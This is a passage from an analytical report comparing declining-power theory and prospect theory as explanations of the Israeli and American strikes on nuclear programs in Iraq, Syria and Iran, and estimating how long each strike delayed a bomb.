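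Netanyahu held off on attacking Iran's nuclear program when the odds of success were poor. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the program back significantly, whereas Iraq and Syria had each had one. Even with a 90 percent chance of success at each site, and assuming the chances were independent, an attacker would have only a 53 percent chance of destroying all six. Israel's army also expected an attack to lead to war with Hezbollah, and American officials had to consider that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers.

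After Israel's victories in 2024, the harm it could expect from striking Iran had fallen, while Netanyahu's description of the nuclear danger had changed far less. Other things had changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that Hezbollah's rockets had protected Iran better than Iran's own centrifuges did. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew.

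### When a feared loss leads to acceptance

Kennedy, Perry and Netanyahu all treated a rival's bomb as nearly intolerable, yet none of them attacked in these episodes. The United States came to live with the Chinese bomb, and India with Pakistan's. The North Korean crisis led to an agreement, but North Korea later built a bomb, which the United States has not tried to destroy. Only Israel eventually attacked, after waiting 13 years. Leaders who feared a loss could therefore still hold back, and they usually looked first for a partner, a disguise or a deal that would make stopping the program less risky.

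Feasibility and retaliation explain these decisions better than framing, at least for China and Iran, where the records of both are fullest. This is weaker evidence against prospect theory than it seems. In the earlier worked example, waiting meant a sure loss of 50 and a strike had a 40 percent chance of success. A leader who maximizes expected value would strike if a failed attempt cost less than about 83, and one who behaves as prospect theory predicts would strike if it cost less than about 106. A war that could devastate Seoul would exceed both limits, so both leaders would wait. Restraint would count against prospect theory only where the choice was close, and these governments seldom wrote down figures precise enough to identify such a case.

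Surprise attacks on nuclear programs outside an ongoing war are too rare for statistics to do much to settle the matter. Fuhrmann counted two, both by Israel, in 1981 and 2007. The United States also fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 and, with Britain, bombed Iraq in 1998, but both attacks followed disputes over the inspections imposed after the Gulf War. A third surprise campaign came in June 2025, against Iran, and a fourth on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran again (Arms Control Association, *The U.S. War on Iran*, 2026). Data that stop in 2000 include only the first of these four.

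With so few cases, even a perfect pattern may mean little. For example, all three countries hit in these campaigns were autocracies. But if 70 percent of the programs that worried other states had belonged to autocracies, three targets picked at random would all be autocracies about a third of the time. The cases are also not independent, because Israel took part in all four campaigns and planned the later ones with the earlier ones in mind. A pattern could therefore reflect how states in general act when their chance to strike is running out, or only how Israel does.

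## Which theory explains the decisions better?

There have been too few strikes for a count to settle much, so the comparison has to rest on how leaders made each decision. There is enough evidence to compare four decisions: Israel's in 1981, 2007 and 2025, and the American one in June 2025. Declining-power theory predicts that leaders will respond to a strike's drawbacks, its odds of success and real deadlines, while prospect theory predicts that they will accept poor odds to escape a sure loss.

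| Decision | Did the leader knowingly accept poor odds? | What changed before the decision? | Did people with the same information frame it differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1981 | No sign of it | Bad news about Iraq's progress, then the approaching start-up; better aircraft had arrived earlier | Probably, but they also disagreed about the facts |
| Israel, 2007 | Perhaps in June, not by September | Start-up approached and a safer plan became ready | Yes about the deadline, no about whether to strike |
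| Israel, 2025 | Partly, because Fordow depended on Trump | A strike became much less dangerous | No dissent in the cabinet |
| United States, 2025 | No, Trump wanted a guarantee of success | A strike became less dangerous, and Israel's war made waiting worse | Yes among his supporters, hardly among his advisers |

### Poor odds

The public records seem to contain no numerical estimate of the chance of success for any of the four strikes, so the leaders' attitude to the odds has to be inferred from their choices and what their advisers told them.

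In 1981 Israel's planners put the pilots in more danger to improve the odds of destroying the reactor. Ford writes that guided weapons would have let the aircraft stay farther from the guns and missiles around Osirak, but bad weather could have disrupted the guidance, so the planners chose unguided bombs. That choice doesn't look like desperation, but it doesn't rule out prospect theory, because the certainty effect also makes people give up a lot to turn a good chance into a nearly certain one.

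The doubters in Begin's government worried more about what a successful raid would achieve. Raz, who led the attack, recalled in The Jerusalem Post's *Osirak raid leader's top fear* that Yadin, Weizman and another minister, Yosef Burg, at first "did not think it would do any good". Begin thought it would, so he was not knowingly accepting poor odds.

Israel's decision in 2025 is harder to classify. At the cabinet meeting on 12 June, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, an official warned that Iran would still hold enriched uranium after the operation. He expected heavy, precise warheads to hit dozens of targets in Israel and lighter ones to hit hundreds more, and he said the conflict would have to end through diplomacy. The ministers, who also knew that only the United States could destroy Fordow, approved the war unanimously.

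That could still have been a good bet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel alone could delay an Iranian bomb by one year and that American bombing would extend the delay to three. If each year of delay is worth 10 points to Israel and the war does 15 points of harm, Israel ends up 5 points worse off if it fights alone and 15 points better off if the Americans join. The war is then worth fighting if the chance of their joining is above 25 percent. Israeli leaders reportedly thought that Trump would probably not use force, but they could have believed that and still put the chance above 25 percent.

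They also tried to improve that chance. On 13 June Netanyahu's adviser Dermer told ministers that Trump was inclined to hit Fordow "but in the right timing". When colleagues proposed bombing Iran's oil refineries, Dermer warned that this might end the war before anyone had struck Fordow. Dermer made this assessment of Trump after the attack had begun, so it doesn't show what odds the cabinet had accepted the day before.

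### Falling costs or looming losses

The falling risk and difficulty of a strike explain the timing of the two 2025 decisions well. Rosner argues in *Why Did Israel Suddenly Attack* that Israel's leaders had believed for decades that they must stop an Iranian bomb, and had now come to believe that they could. Wark, in *The "hardest decision" for pre-emptive war*, also suspects that opportunity mattered more than the threat. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense institute, calls the weakness of Iran's partners and air defenses a rare opportunity, but notes that Iran's nuclear progress mattered too. All three are outside opinions, but they fit the order of events.

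The American estimate put the threat much further in the future. The BESA Center cites a leaked intelligence report from May 2025 that Iran could have missiles able to reach the United States within a decade. That estimate is a poor explanation for bombing Iran's nuclear program in June, though it might be a reason to stop the program eventually. In the same study, the center says Israel's success let Trump join a winning campaign at little risk to American lives. Bob reports in *Israel's target bank in Iran expanded after US showed interest* that on the evening of 18 June, five days after Israel's first attack, Trump told Netanyahu he had already decided to strike.

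Prospect theory better explains the timing of the 1981 decision. According to Time, Begin's ministers discussed an attack in autumn 1980 partly because of an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. The ambassador's exaggerated figure for Iraq's uranium then led Begin to call the emergency meeting that approved a raid in principle. Both times, the cabinet was responding to bad news about the target, while the air force's abilities stayed much the same.

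But a decision in principle required little of Israel, which could still reverse it. The first planned date for the raid was about half a year later, so the bad news made ministers more willing to strike eventually without making them rush.

By September 2007, Israel's cabinet both faced a looming loss and had a safer plan, so June is the more useful month for comparing the two theories. Ministers had heard by then that the reactor was close to start-up, but they had no safer plan. If the looming loss alone had driven the decision, the cabinet would have struck in June, as some ministers wanted.

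### Same evidence, different frames

About half of those who spoke when Israel's cabinet debated the raid in 1981 opposed it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. They feared that it would unite the Arab world, damage the peace with Egypt, bring an American and European embargo, and lead to the destruction of Israel's own reactor at Dimona. Begin feared an Iraqi bomb. Both camps were trying to avoid losses, but the opponents were trying to protect things Israel already had.

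This is a problem for anyone who expects loss aversion to favor hawks. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, a critical review of their work, argues that they should have asked whether each bias could also produce dovish choices. Loss aversion probably did so in Begin's cabinet, since a minister who saw the treaty with Egypt as part of the status quo had reason to vote against a strike that might endanger it.

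Israeli leaders had also heard the argument that the loss was uncertain. In July 1980 the French ambassador told their foreign minister that it would be lunacy for Iraq to acquire nuclear arms, because Jews and Arabs lived so close together in Israel that a bomb would kill many thousands of Arabs. The Israelis were unconvinced, which could reflect a fixed frame or simply a low opinion of Saddam Hussein's judgment.

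The clearest disagreement over framing was between Barak and Olmert in August 2007. They had the same briefings, but only Olmert treated the reactor's start-up as the point of no return. But they also had different estimates of what bombing a running reactor would do to the Euphrates, and their disagreement affected only the date of the strike.

The 2025 vote was unanimous, leaving no dissenters to compare with those who voted in favor, because several likely dissenters had already left the government. In Washington, the sharpest split was among Trump's supporters, with Tucker Carlson fearing another Middle Eastern war and Mark Levin an Iranian bomb. Neither had Trump's intelligence briefings, so their disagreement isn't a reliable test of the theories either.

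### Stakes and reference points chosen afterwards

Critics can accuse each theory of being flexible enough to fit any decision. A rationalist can make any strike look worthwhile by assuming that the rival's bomb would do enough harm. Bocconi University's *Airpower Deterrence and New Iran War* (2026) comes close to doing this. It concedes that nobody can fully reconstruct the decision to launch the joint American and Israeli strikes of 2026, but finds the "structural logic" clear, because a bomb would have given Iran more bargaining power. That logic had applied for decades, so it can't explain why the strikes came in 2026.

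Very high stakes should make leaders impatient, and historians can check whether they were. In the earlier example of the Syrian raid, waiting for the safer plan made sense if the risk of losing the chance to strike was below about 16 percent. If destroying the reactor were worth ten times as much and a war were just as bad as before, that limit would fall to about 1.5 percent. A rationalist who says the stakes were enormous must therefore also show that leaders thought waiting was almost perfectly safe.

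Barak did think so, because he kept the large raid in reserve. Israel's long wait after October 2024 fits the theory only if its leaders were confident they would detect an Iranian dash for a bomb. They apparently were, which makes their later public worry about an undetected dash less convincing.

Prospect theorists can choose the reference point after the event. Asia Times applied the theory to the 2026 war and argued that every major player saw itself as losing and so became willing to take great risks. If they all saw themselves as losing, the theory can't explain why they behaved differently. In June 2025 Iran had lost far more than its enemies, so the theory would predict a risky response, but Iran gave warning before it retaliated against the United States.

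A reference point that stayed the same also can't explain a change in behavior. Netanyahu regarded an Iranian bomb as an intolerable loss in both 2012 and 2025, but he attacked only in 2025. Something else must have changed, and the most obvious possible psychological explanation is the Hamas attack of October 2023. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* says Israeli leaders became more willing to reshape the region after that attack. But a year later they passed up the chance to hit Iran's exposed nuclear sites.

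Begin's reference point is easier to establish because Ambassador Lewis recorded Begin's views well before the raid. But prospect theory lacks evidence that those views led him to take a bad gamble in 1981.

The theorist can also choose whose loss matters. A politician about to lose office might gamble with the country's safety to keep it. Ford quotes a writer who guessed in late 1980 that Begin might "gamble on a major military adventure". This was at least a prediction made before the event, although the writer had Syria and Lebanon in mind. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The 12-Day War* similarly argues that conflict abroad meant political survival at home for Netanyahu. Olmert's silence about the 2007 raid does not fit this view well.

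In experiments, researchers can set the reference point in advance, but the choices they present differ from the ones these leaders faced. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used fourteen online surveys to apply prospect theory to deaths in an imagined war with Iran. Respondents compared a ground war that would kill up to 40,000 more troops with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The researchers told them that the strike would reduce further troop deaths to zero, so they did not have to judge whether it would work. Trump repeatedly asked whether a strike on Fordow would work.

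### Fatalism

Tierney's *The Iron Dice* (2024) offers a different psychological explanation. Tierney points out that most windows of opportunity close without a war. When Japan defeated Russia in 1905, for example, Germany had a chance to crush France, Russia's ally, but chose peace. Tierney thinks a window may be enough to cause war if leaders are also fatalistic, meaning they believe they have little or no power over events. Leaders who think war is coming anyway prefer to fight while they are still stronger, and they dismiss the other side's peace offers as attempts to play for time.

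Tierney argues that fatalism spares leaders the pain of feeling responsible. He therefore expects it most when a war looks destructive and imminent. He expects its extreme form in dictatorships, where leaders have fewer people to blame and fewer critics to correct them. His cases are Germany and Britain in 1914, and Japan and the United States in 1941. When a Japanese report found that Japan's war production was a tenth of America's, the army ordered all copies destroyed. Yet Japan's commanders were inventive about tactics, and fitted torpedoes with wooden fins so they would work in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor.

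Some of this sounds like Israel in 2025. Netanyahu told his ministers in private that Israel would not exist if it did not act, and his planners were as resourceful as Japan's. But Israel is a democracy, and Tierney expects fatalism to be less extreme in democracies. Netanyahu also implied that acting could prevent the disaster, whereas a true fatalist thinks war will come whatever he does. Tierney also expects fatalistic leaders to care less about feasibility and to avoid critics. But Begin, by Raz's account, wanted to wait until his cabinet was united, and in 2007 the Israelis spent the summer redesigning the raid.

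Trump's decision fits better in one respect, because an Israeli attack already looked highly likely when he spoke of having to help. Tierney counts an accurate belief that one lacks control as rational, and the expectation that Israel would attack was accurate. But Trump had more control than his remark implied, because Israel badly wanted American bombers.

### Could both theories be right?

The theories might explain different parts of a decision. Declining power could explain why a leader considered a strike, and prospect theory could explain why the leader overrode objections to it. Renshon's psychological account of preventive war already combines them. A review on the website of the bookseller Schweitzer Online lists six factors in his theory, including declining relative power, a brief window to act, and black-and-white thinking.

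This division of labor holds only if a leader accepts his advisers' estimates but still overrules their objections. It fails if he overrules them because his own estimates differ, or if the objections disappear once the plan improves. It is also weakened if another leader with the same view of the threat gives way because the likely consequences of a strike look too severe.

Begin comes closest to the condition, since he went ahead despite objections from his intelligence chiefs and Peres. But he and the head of military intelligence disagreed about how soon Iraq could build a bomb, and he spent months winning over his ministers. In 2007 Barak dropped his objection when the air force produced a better plan. Netanyahu faced many objectors in 2010–12, and they prevailed, but by 2025 he had few left to override. Trump's advisers mostly deferred to him.

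The evidence fits better with the roles reversed. A leader's framing determined whether he considered the rival's bomb intolerable, which led him to consider a strike. Costs and odds then determined whether and when he acted. Olmert decided that Syria's reactor had to be destroyed as soon as he saw the evidence of it, but he waited for a raid that was unlikely to start a war. Kennedy's dread of a Chinese bomb led to plans but no attack.

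This version would be wrong if a leader who could tolerate the rival's bomb attacked just because it was easy, or if one attacked after the risks had grown and with no deadline approaching. It also leaves prospect theory little to explain, because thinking a bomb intolerable is a judgment about harm, which any rationalist can include in the strike test. Prospect theory's distinctive claim is that people take bad gambles to escape sure losses, and that claim has the weakest support in these four cases.

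### A verdict on each decision

Declining-power theory better explains the timing of Israel's 2025 attack (high confidence). Confidence that it explains the whole decision is only moderate, because the cabinet went to war without knowing whether anyone would destroy Fordow. A record of what ministers expected Trump to do could show that they knowingly took a bad gamble.

We have high confidence that Trump was not making the desperate gamble prospect theory predicts when he decided to strike Iran in 2025, and moderate confidence that declining-power theory explains his decision better. The latter theory explains why leaving Fordow alone looked worse after 13 June, but it is less useful for explaining his wish to share in a success.

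Declining-power theory better explains Israel's 1981 decision, though only with moderate confidence. Psychology also had the most room to matter in this case, because the effects prospect theory describes change a decision only when the choice is close. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* reports that Sharon, who supported the raid, called it perhaps the hardest decision any Israeli government had faced. If Begin's family history led him to believe the shorter estimate of Iraq's nuclear timeline, it could have decided the choice without making him reckless.

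Declining-power theory explains Israel's decisions in 2007 slightly better, but confidence in this judgment is low. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews by people who were still arguing about who had been right. It would help most to know how likely Olmert and the army thought war was when they were ready to launch the big raid in June.

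## How much time did the strikes buy?

Iraq never built a nuclear weapon after the 1981 raid. Syria has not built one since 2007, and nobody has produced evidence that Iran has built one since June 2025. All three might have gone without a weapon even if they had not been bombed, so these outcomes don't show that the strikes caused a delay. The delay from a strike is the time between when the country would have got its first bomb without the raid and when it would get one after it. Historians know at least one of those dates for a country that eventually builds a bomb, but they know neither for these three.

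Suppose a raid destroys a reactor that would have given its owner a bomb in 1990. If the owner rebuilds the reactor and gets the bomb in 1995, the raid delayed the bomb by five years. If the owner switches to another method and finishes in 1992, the delay was two years. Now suppose instead that inspectors would have kept the owner from ever using the reactor for weapons, and that the raid provokes a secret program that succeeds in 1995. In that case, the same damage to the reactor brought the bomb closer.

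When officials announce a delay after a strike, they usually mean something narrower than the delay in getting a bomb, such as how long repairs will take. Repair time is easier to estimate, but it equals the delay in getting a bomb only if the country was on its way to one and has to replace exactly what it lost.

### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

Expert estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could produce differed greatly. Reiter collected them in 2005 in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed for a first bomb. Where a source gives only a yearly output, the calculation uses the inspectors' assumption that a bomb requires eight kilograms of plutonium.

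| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to a first bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Not stated | 10 to 30 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Not stated | 4 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | About 4 months |

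Osirak was an inefficient source of plutonium because a reactor cooled by ordinary water has few neutrons to spare. Iraq could have raised the output by adding uranium to the core and surrounding it with a uranium blanket. The CIA thought a blanket might increase production to 10 kilograms a year, but strongly doubted that Iraq could build one without the French or the IAEA noticing. The CIA and Israel may therefore have disagreed more about what Iraq could hide than about how much plutonium the reactor could physically produce.

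The raid may have been useful even if the low estimates are right. The reactor was due to start in the summer of 1981. At two kilograms a year, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb by 1985, and at one kilogram a year by 1989, before it invaded Kuwait. Of these estimates, only the Congressional Research Service's is so low that Iraq would not have had enough plutonium until after the Gulf War. Reiter's case therefore depends mostly on whether anyone would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

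### Would inspectors have caught it?

Reiter thinks French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have noticed if Iraq had used Osirak to make plutonium for a bomb. Making enough for one bomb would have required moving radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. The inspectors planned to visit every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. Even if Iraq had fooled all of them, the reactor would have burned more fuel than normal research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

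Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress after the raid that Iraq could have beaten these safeguards. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after Iran's attack in 1980, saying the building was unsafe. Richter and other critics also said that Iraq could move material between visits, or use a wartime blackout to blind the cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 episode, that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, and that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreigners.

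Accounts from Iraqi scientists are of limited help. Imad Khadduri called the idea of secretly making plutonium at Osirak "delusional". Khidhir Hamza wrote in 1998 that Iraq had expected to evade the inspectors, but said in 2003 that cheating with that reactor was difficult. A former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza concluded that Hamza exaggerated his experiences.

Reiter's argument is strong for the early 1980s but weaker for later years. By his own account, Iraq's agreement to let French technicians inspect the site ran only until 1989. The risk of being caught would also have deterred Iraq only while it had something to lose. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract bomb material from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, which the Gulf War ended within months. With a working Osirak, Iraq might have tried the same thing with more material.

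### What Iraq did after the raid

Saddam Hussein imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and set him to work on a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Hussein to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing.

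Braut-Hegghammer, working from new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a covert weapons program but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route, uranium enrichment. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, quote her judgment that the most important consequence was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. They also report her caution that Iraq's case was unusual and should not be used to predict how another country would respond.

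Reiter writes that in December 1979 Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but Braut-Hegghammer finds no covert weapons program until after the Osirak raid. Reiter's source is Hamza's memoir, so the claim warrants some caution. Both could be right if Hussein gave the order and little came of it before the raid.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997.

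### The case for calling the raid a success

Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. In support of such claims, Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which brought supply and engineering problems it never solved. If Israel had left the reactor alone, he argues, Iraq could have spent the same money on secret plutonium reactors.

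Iraq started a secret reactor project in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and it depended on pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the bombed site. Reiter doubts that Iraq would have begun it so early if Osirak had been working. He also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses or the neutron source. They would have needed both for a bomb made from either plutonium or enriched uranium, so Iraq probably would not have had a working weapon by 1991 even without the raid.

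The length of the delay depends on which of these assumptions one accepts. On the French estimate, Iraq would have had its first eight kilograms of plutonium in 1983 if inspectors had posed no obstacle. Its centrifuges would have produced enough uranium for a bomb about ten years later, so the raid caused a delay of a decade. On the CIA's estimate, the plutonium would have been ready in 1989, and the delay was four or five years. If Reiter is right that Osirak would never have supplied a bomb, the raid caused no delay and may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer by provoking a larger secret program.

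Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues more modestly that the raid only set Iraq back, but that this was enough, because Iraq had no bomb when it fought the Gulf War, and the sanctions and inspections that followed ended the program for good. This argument holds only if Iraq could have built a bomb by 1991 without the raid, which Reiter disputes. Pollack also credits the raid for Hussein's timing, which Begin could not have predicted in 1981. If Hussein had invaded Kuwait in 1995 instead of 1990, he might have had two bombs.

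The raid probably bought Israel little time. Confidence in this is only moderate, because nobody knows how Hussein would have treated the inspectors once he had a working reactor and was trying to win a war.

### Why Syria never rebuilt

Syria demolished what was left of al-Kibar within weeks and put up another building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of chemically processed natural uranium that matched nothing Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

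Syria did not try to build another reactor, as far as outsiders know. It had relied on North Korean help, which the raid and the American briefing of 2008 exposed, and inspectors were asking questions. Civil war broke out in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured the region around the site. President Assad no longer had secure territory or spare money for a reactor. The bombing accounts for the first three and a half years without one, and after that the civil war would probably have prevented one by itself.

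It is harder to say when Syria would have had a bomb if Israel had not bombed al-Kibar. A reactor like North Korea's can make roughly six kilograms of plutonium a year. If al-Kibar had run steadily from early 2008, its fuel could have contained enough plutonium for two bombs by the time the civil war began. But Syria had no known plant for extracting the plutonium, and building one in secret could have taken years.

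Israelis have since argued that the raid kept a reactor out of the hands of the Islamic State. The group would have captured a dangerously radioactive building, but it could not have made a nuclear weapon without a reprocessing plant. The raid still looks better in hindsight than it could have in 2007, when nobody was planning for a civil war.

Inspectors have never established what became of the roughly 50 tons of natural uranium that the reactor's first load of fuel would have required. In 2024 they took samples at three other places with suspected links to the reactor and found more particles of processed uranium at one of them.

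### Months or years for Iran?

American and Israeli officials disagreed about the damage to Iran's program within days of the US strike in June 2025. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked that week, put the setback at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's atomic energy commission said the American and Israeli attacks together had set the program back "many years". In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

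Some of these officials worked for Trump, who had already called the plants obliterated, so a short estimate of the delay would have been awkward for them. The Defense Intelligence Agency had low confidence in its leaked assessment because analysts had written it before they knew much about the damage underground.

The Pentagon and Grossi were also estimating different things. Replacing a plant as big as Natanz would take years, but Iran does not need a plant that big to make a few bombs. By Holdren's figures, a small remnant of its centrifuges and uranium could be enough to do that within months. The Pentagon could therefore be right about the time needed to rebuild the industry, and Grossi about the time needed to start enriching again.

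In the summer of 2025, American analysts also estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon if it decided to, according to a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco. This was the total time to a bomb, so it doesn't mean the strikes caused a year's delay. If Iran had needed six months before the strikes, for example, they added at most six more.

An even larger uncertainty is whether Iran would have built a bomb at all. American intelligence agencies had judged that it was not building one. If they were right, and Iran would have stayed close to a bomb without building one for another ten years, then destroying its centrifuges gave outsiders more warning but did not delay a weapon.

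### Losing sight of the uranium

The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel attacked, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and in November Grossi told the IAEA board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked. On 20 November the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

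The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched to up to 20 percent and about six tons enriched to up to 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done. The agency can no longer give the size, composition or location of any of this stockpile. It lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran may have kept outside the bombed plants.

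Most of the 60 percent uranium is probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security of 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, which would leave roughly 75 to 95 at Natanz. Iran keeps the material as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not take heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in satellite images. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

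The new enrichment plant that Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025 is also at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026. Seventeen months after Iran's declaration, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and it called its lack of information about Iran's uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern". Iran says the plant was also attacked, but nobody has been able to check this.

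The loss of inspections makes any estimate of the delay unreliable. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Iran can neither recover its uranium nor run a hidden set of centrifuges, and would need two years to build a bomb, and a 20 percent chance that it can do both and would need six months. The average is about 20 months, but a government worried about a secret program will plan for six. The bombing gave Israel and the United States much more reason to be suspicious, which makes another attack more likely by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning.

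### The second war and what followed

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire and two days after a round of US-Iran talks in Geneva. They also had aims beyond the nuclear program. But if leaders in either country had believed that the 2025 strikes had delayed the program by many years, they would have had difficulty justifying a second war on nuclear grounds.

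The new war added little to the delay. Slattery and colleagues found that after two months of fighting, American analysts had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) gives the same estimate, still about a year, and describes the damage to the nuclear program as "minimal". The campaign had concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel hit several important nuclear sites. The enrichment plants were already largely wrecked, and what remained of the program was mostly buried uranium and knowledge.

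Iran reported four attacks on the site of its working nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. The reactor was undamaged, but a small error could have had very serious consequences. In 1981 the Israeli government had argued that no Israeli leader could bomb an operating reactor because of the fallout.

The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June setting out how the war might end. A week later, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quoted Grossi as saying inspections would go ahead. They have not resumed at any of the bombed sites. By late July, the United States was carrying out strikes, and US intelligence analysts doubted the strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s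 Negotiating Position* (2026). The analysts thought the two countries were stuck between peace and war.

On 1 September the IAEA repeated that it could not establish how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Eight days later its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over a new site, the deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain complex near Natanz, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

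Iran's position hardened in November. A deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Stephen N R (2026), in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept*). A former adviser to the supreme leader suggested that Iran might enrich to 90 percent for propulsion systems, but this was not an official decision. The IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them (Rahman (2026), in *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

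As of early December 2026, no verified evidence shows that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move toward a bomb. The strikes wrecked all three enrichment plants it was known to be operating. But Iran may still have most of the uranium, and it now has more reason to want a weapon. Ali Khamenei, who suspended the weapons program in 2003, is dead, and his son Mojtaba has succeeded him. Whether the strikes delayed or hastened an Iranian bomb depends largely on what Mojtaba decides.

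### Why some delays last

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that bombing had delayed some nuclear programs, but that the results varied a good deal. The three targets in this report differed in several ways that could explain this variation.

| | Iraq after 1981 | Syria after 2007 | Iran after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker had to destroy | One reactor | One reactor | Several plants, plus uranium it could not reach |
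| Foreign supply | France did not rebuild the reactor, but others sold enrichment equipment | Depended on North Korea | Builds its own centrifuges |
| Knowledge | Leading scientists survived | Little sign of skills independent of North Korea | Israel killed senior scientists, but long experience of enrichment remains |
| Will to rebuild | Grew after the raid | No sign of it | Unknown, with a stronger motive |
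| Freedom to rebuild | Wide until 1991 | Narrow, then almost none after 2011 | Limited by the threat of more bombing |
| Delay | Disputed, from about 15 years to less than zero | Lasting | Months to two years in most 2025 estimates |

A nuclear program that depends on a single facility is easier to raid, but destroying that facility does not guarantee a long delay. Osirak was as concentrated a target as al-Kibar, yet Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after the raid. France's refusal to rebuild the reactor then mattered less, because Iraq no longer needed one. Iraq could make this change because it had money, scientists and willing sellers. West German suppliers provided centrifuge technology, and other equipment came from Japan and Yugoslavia.

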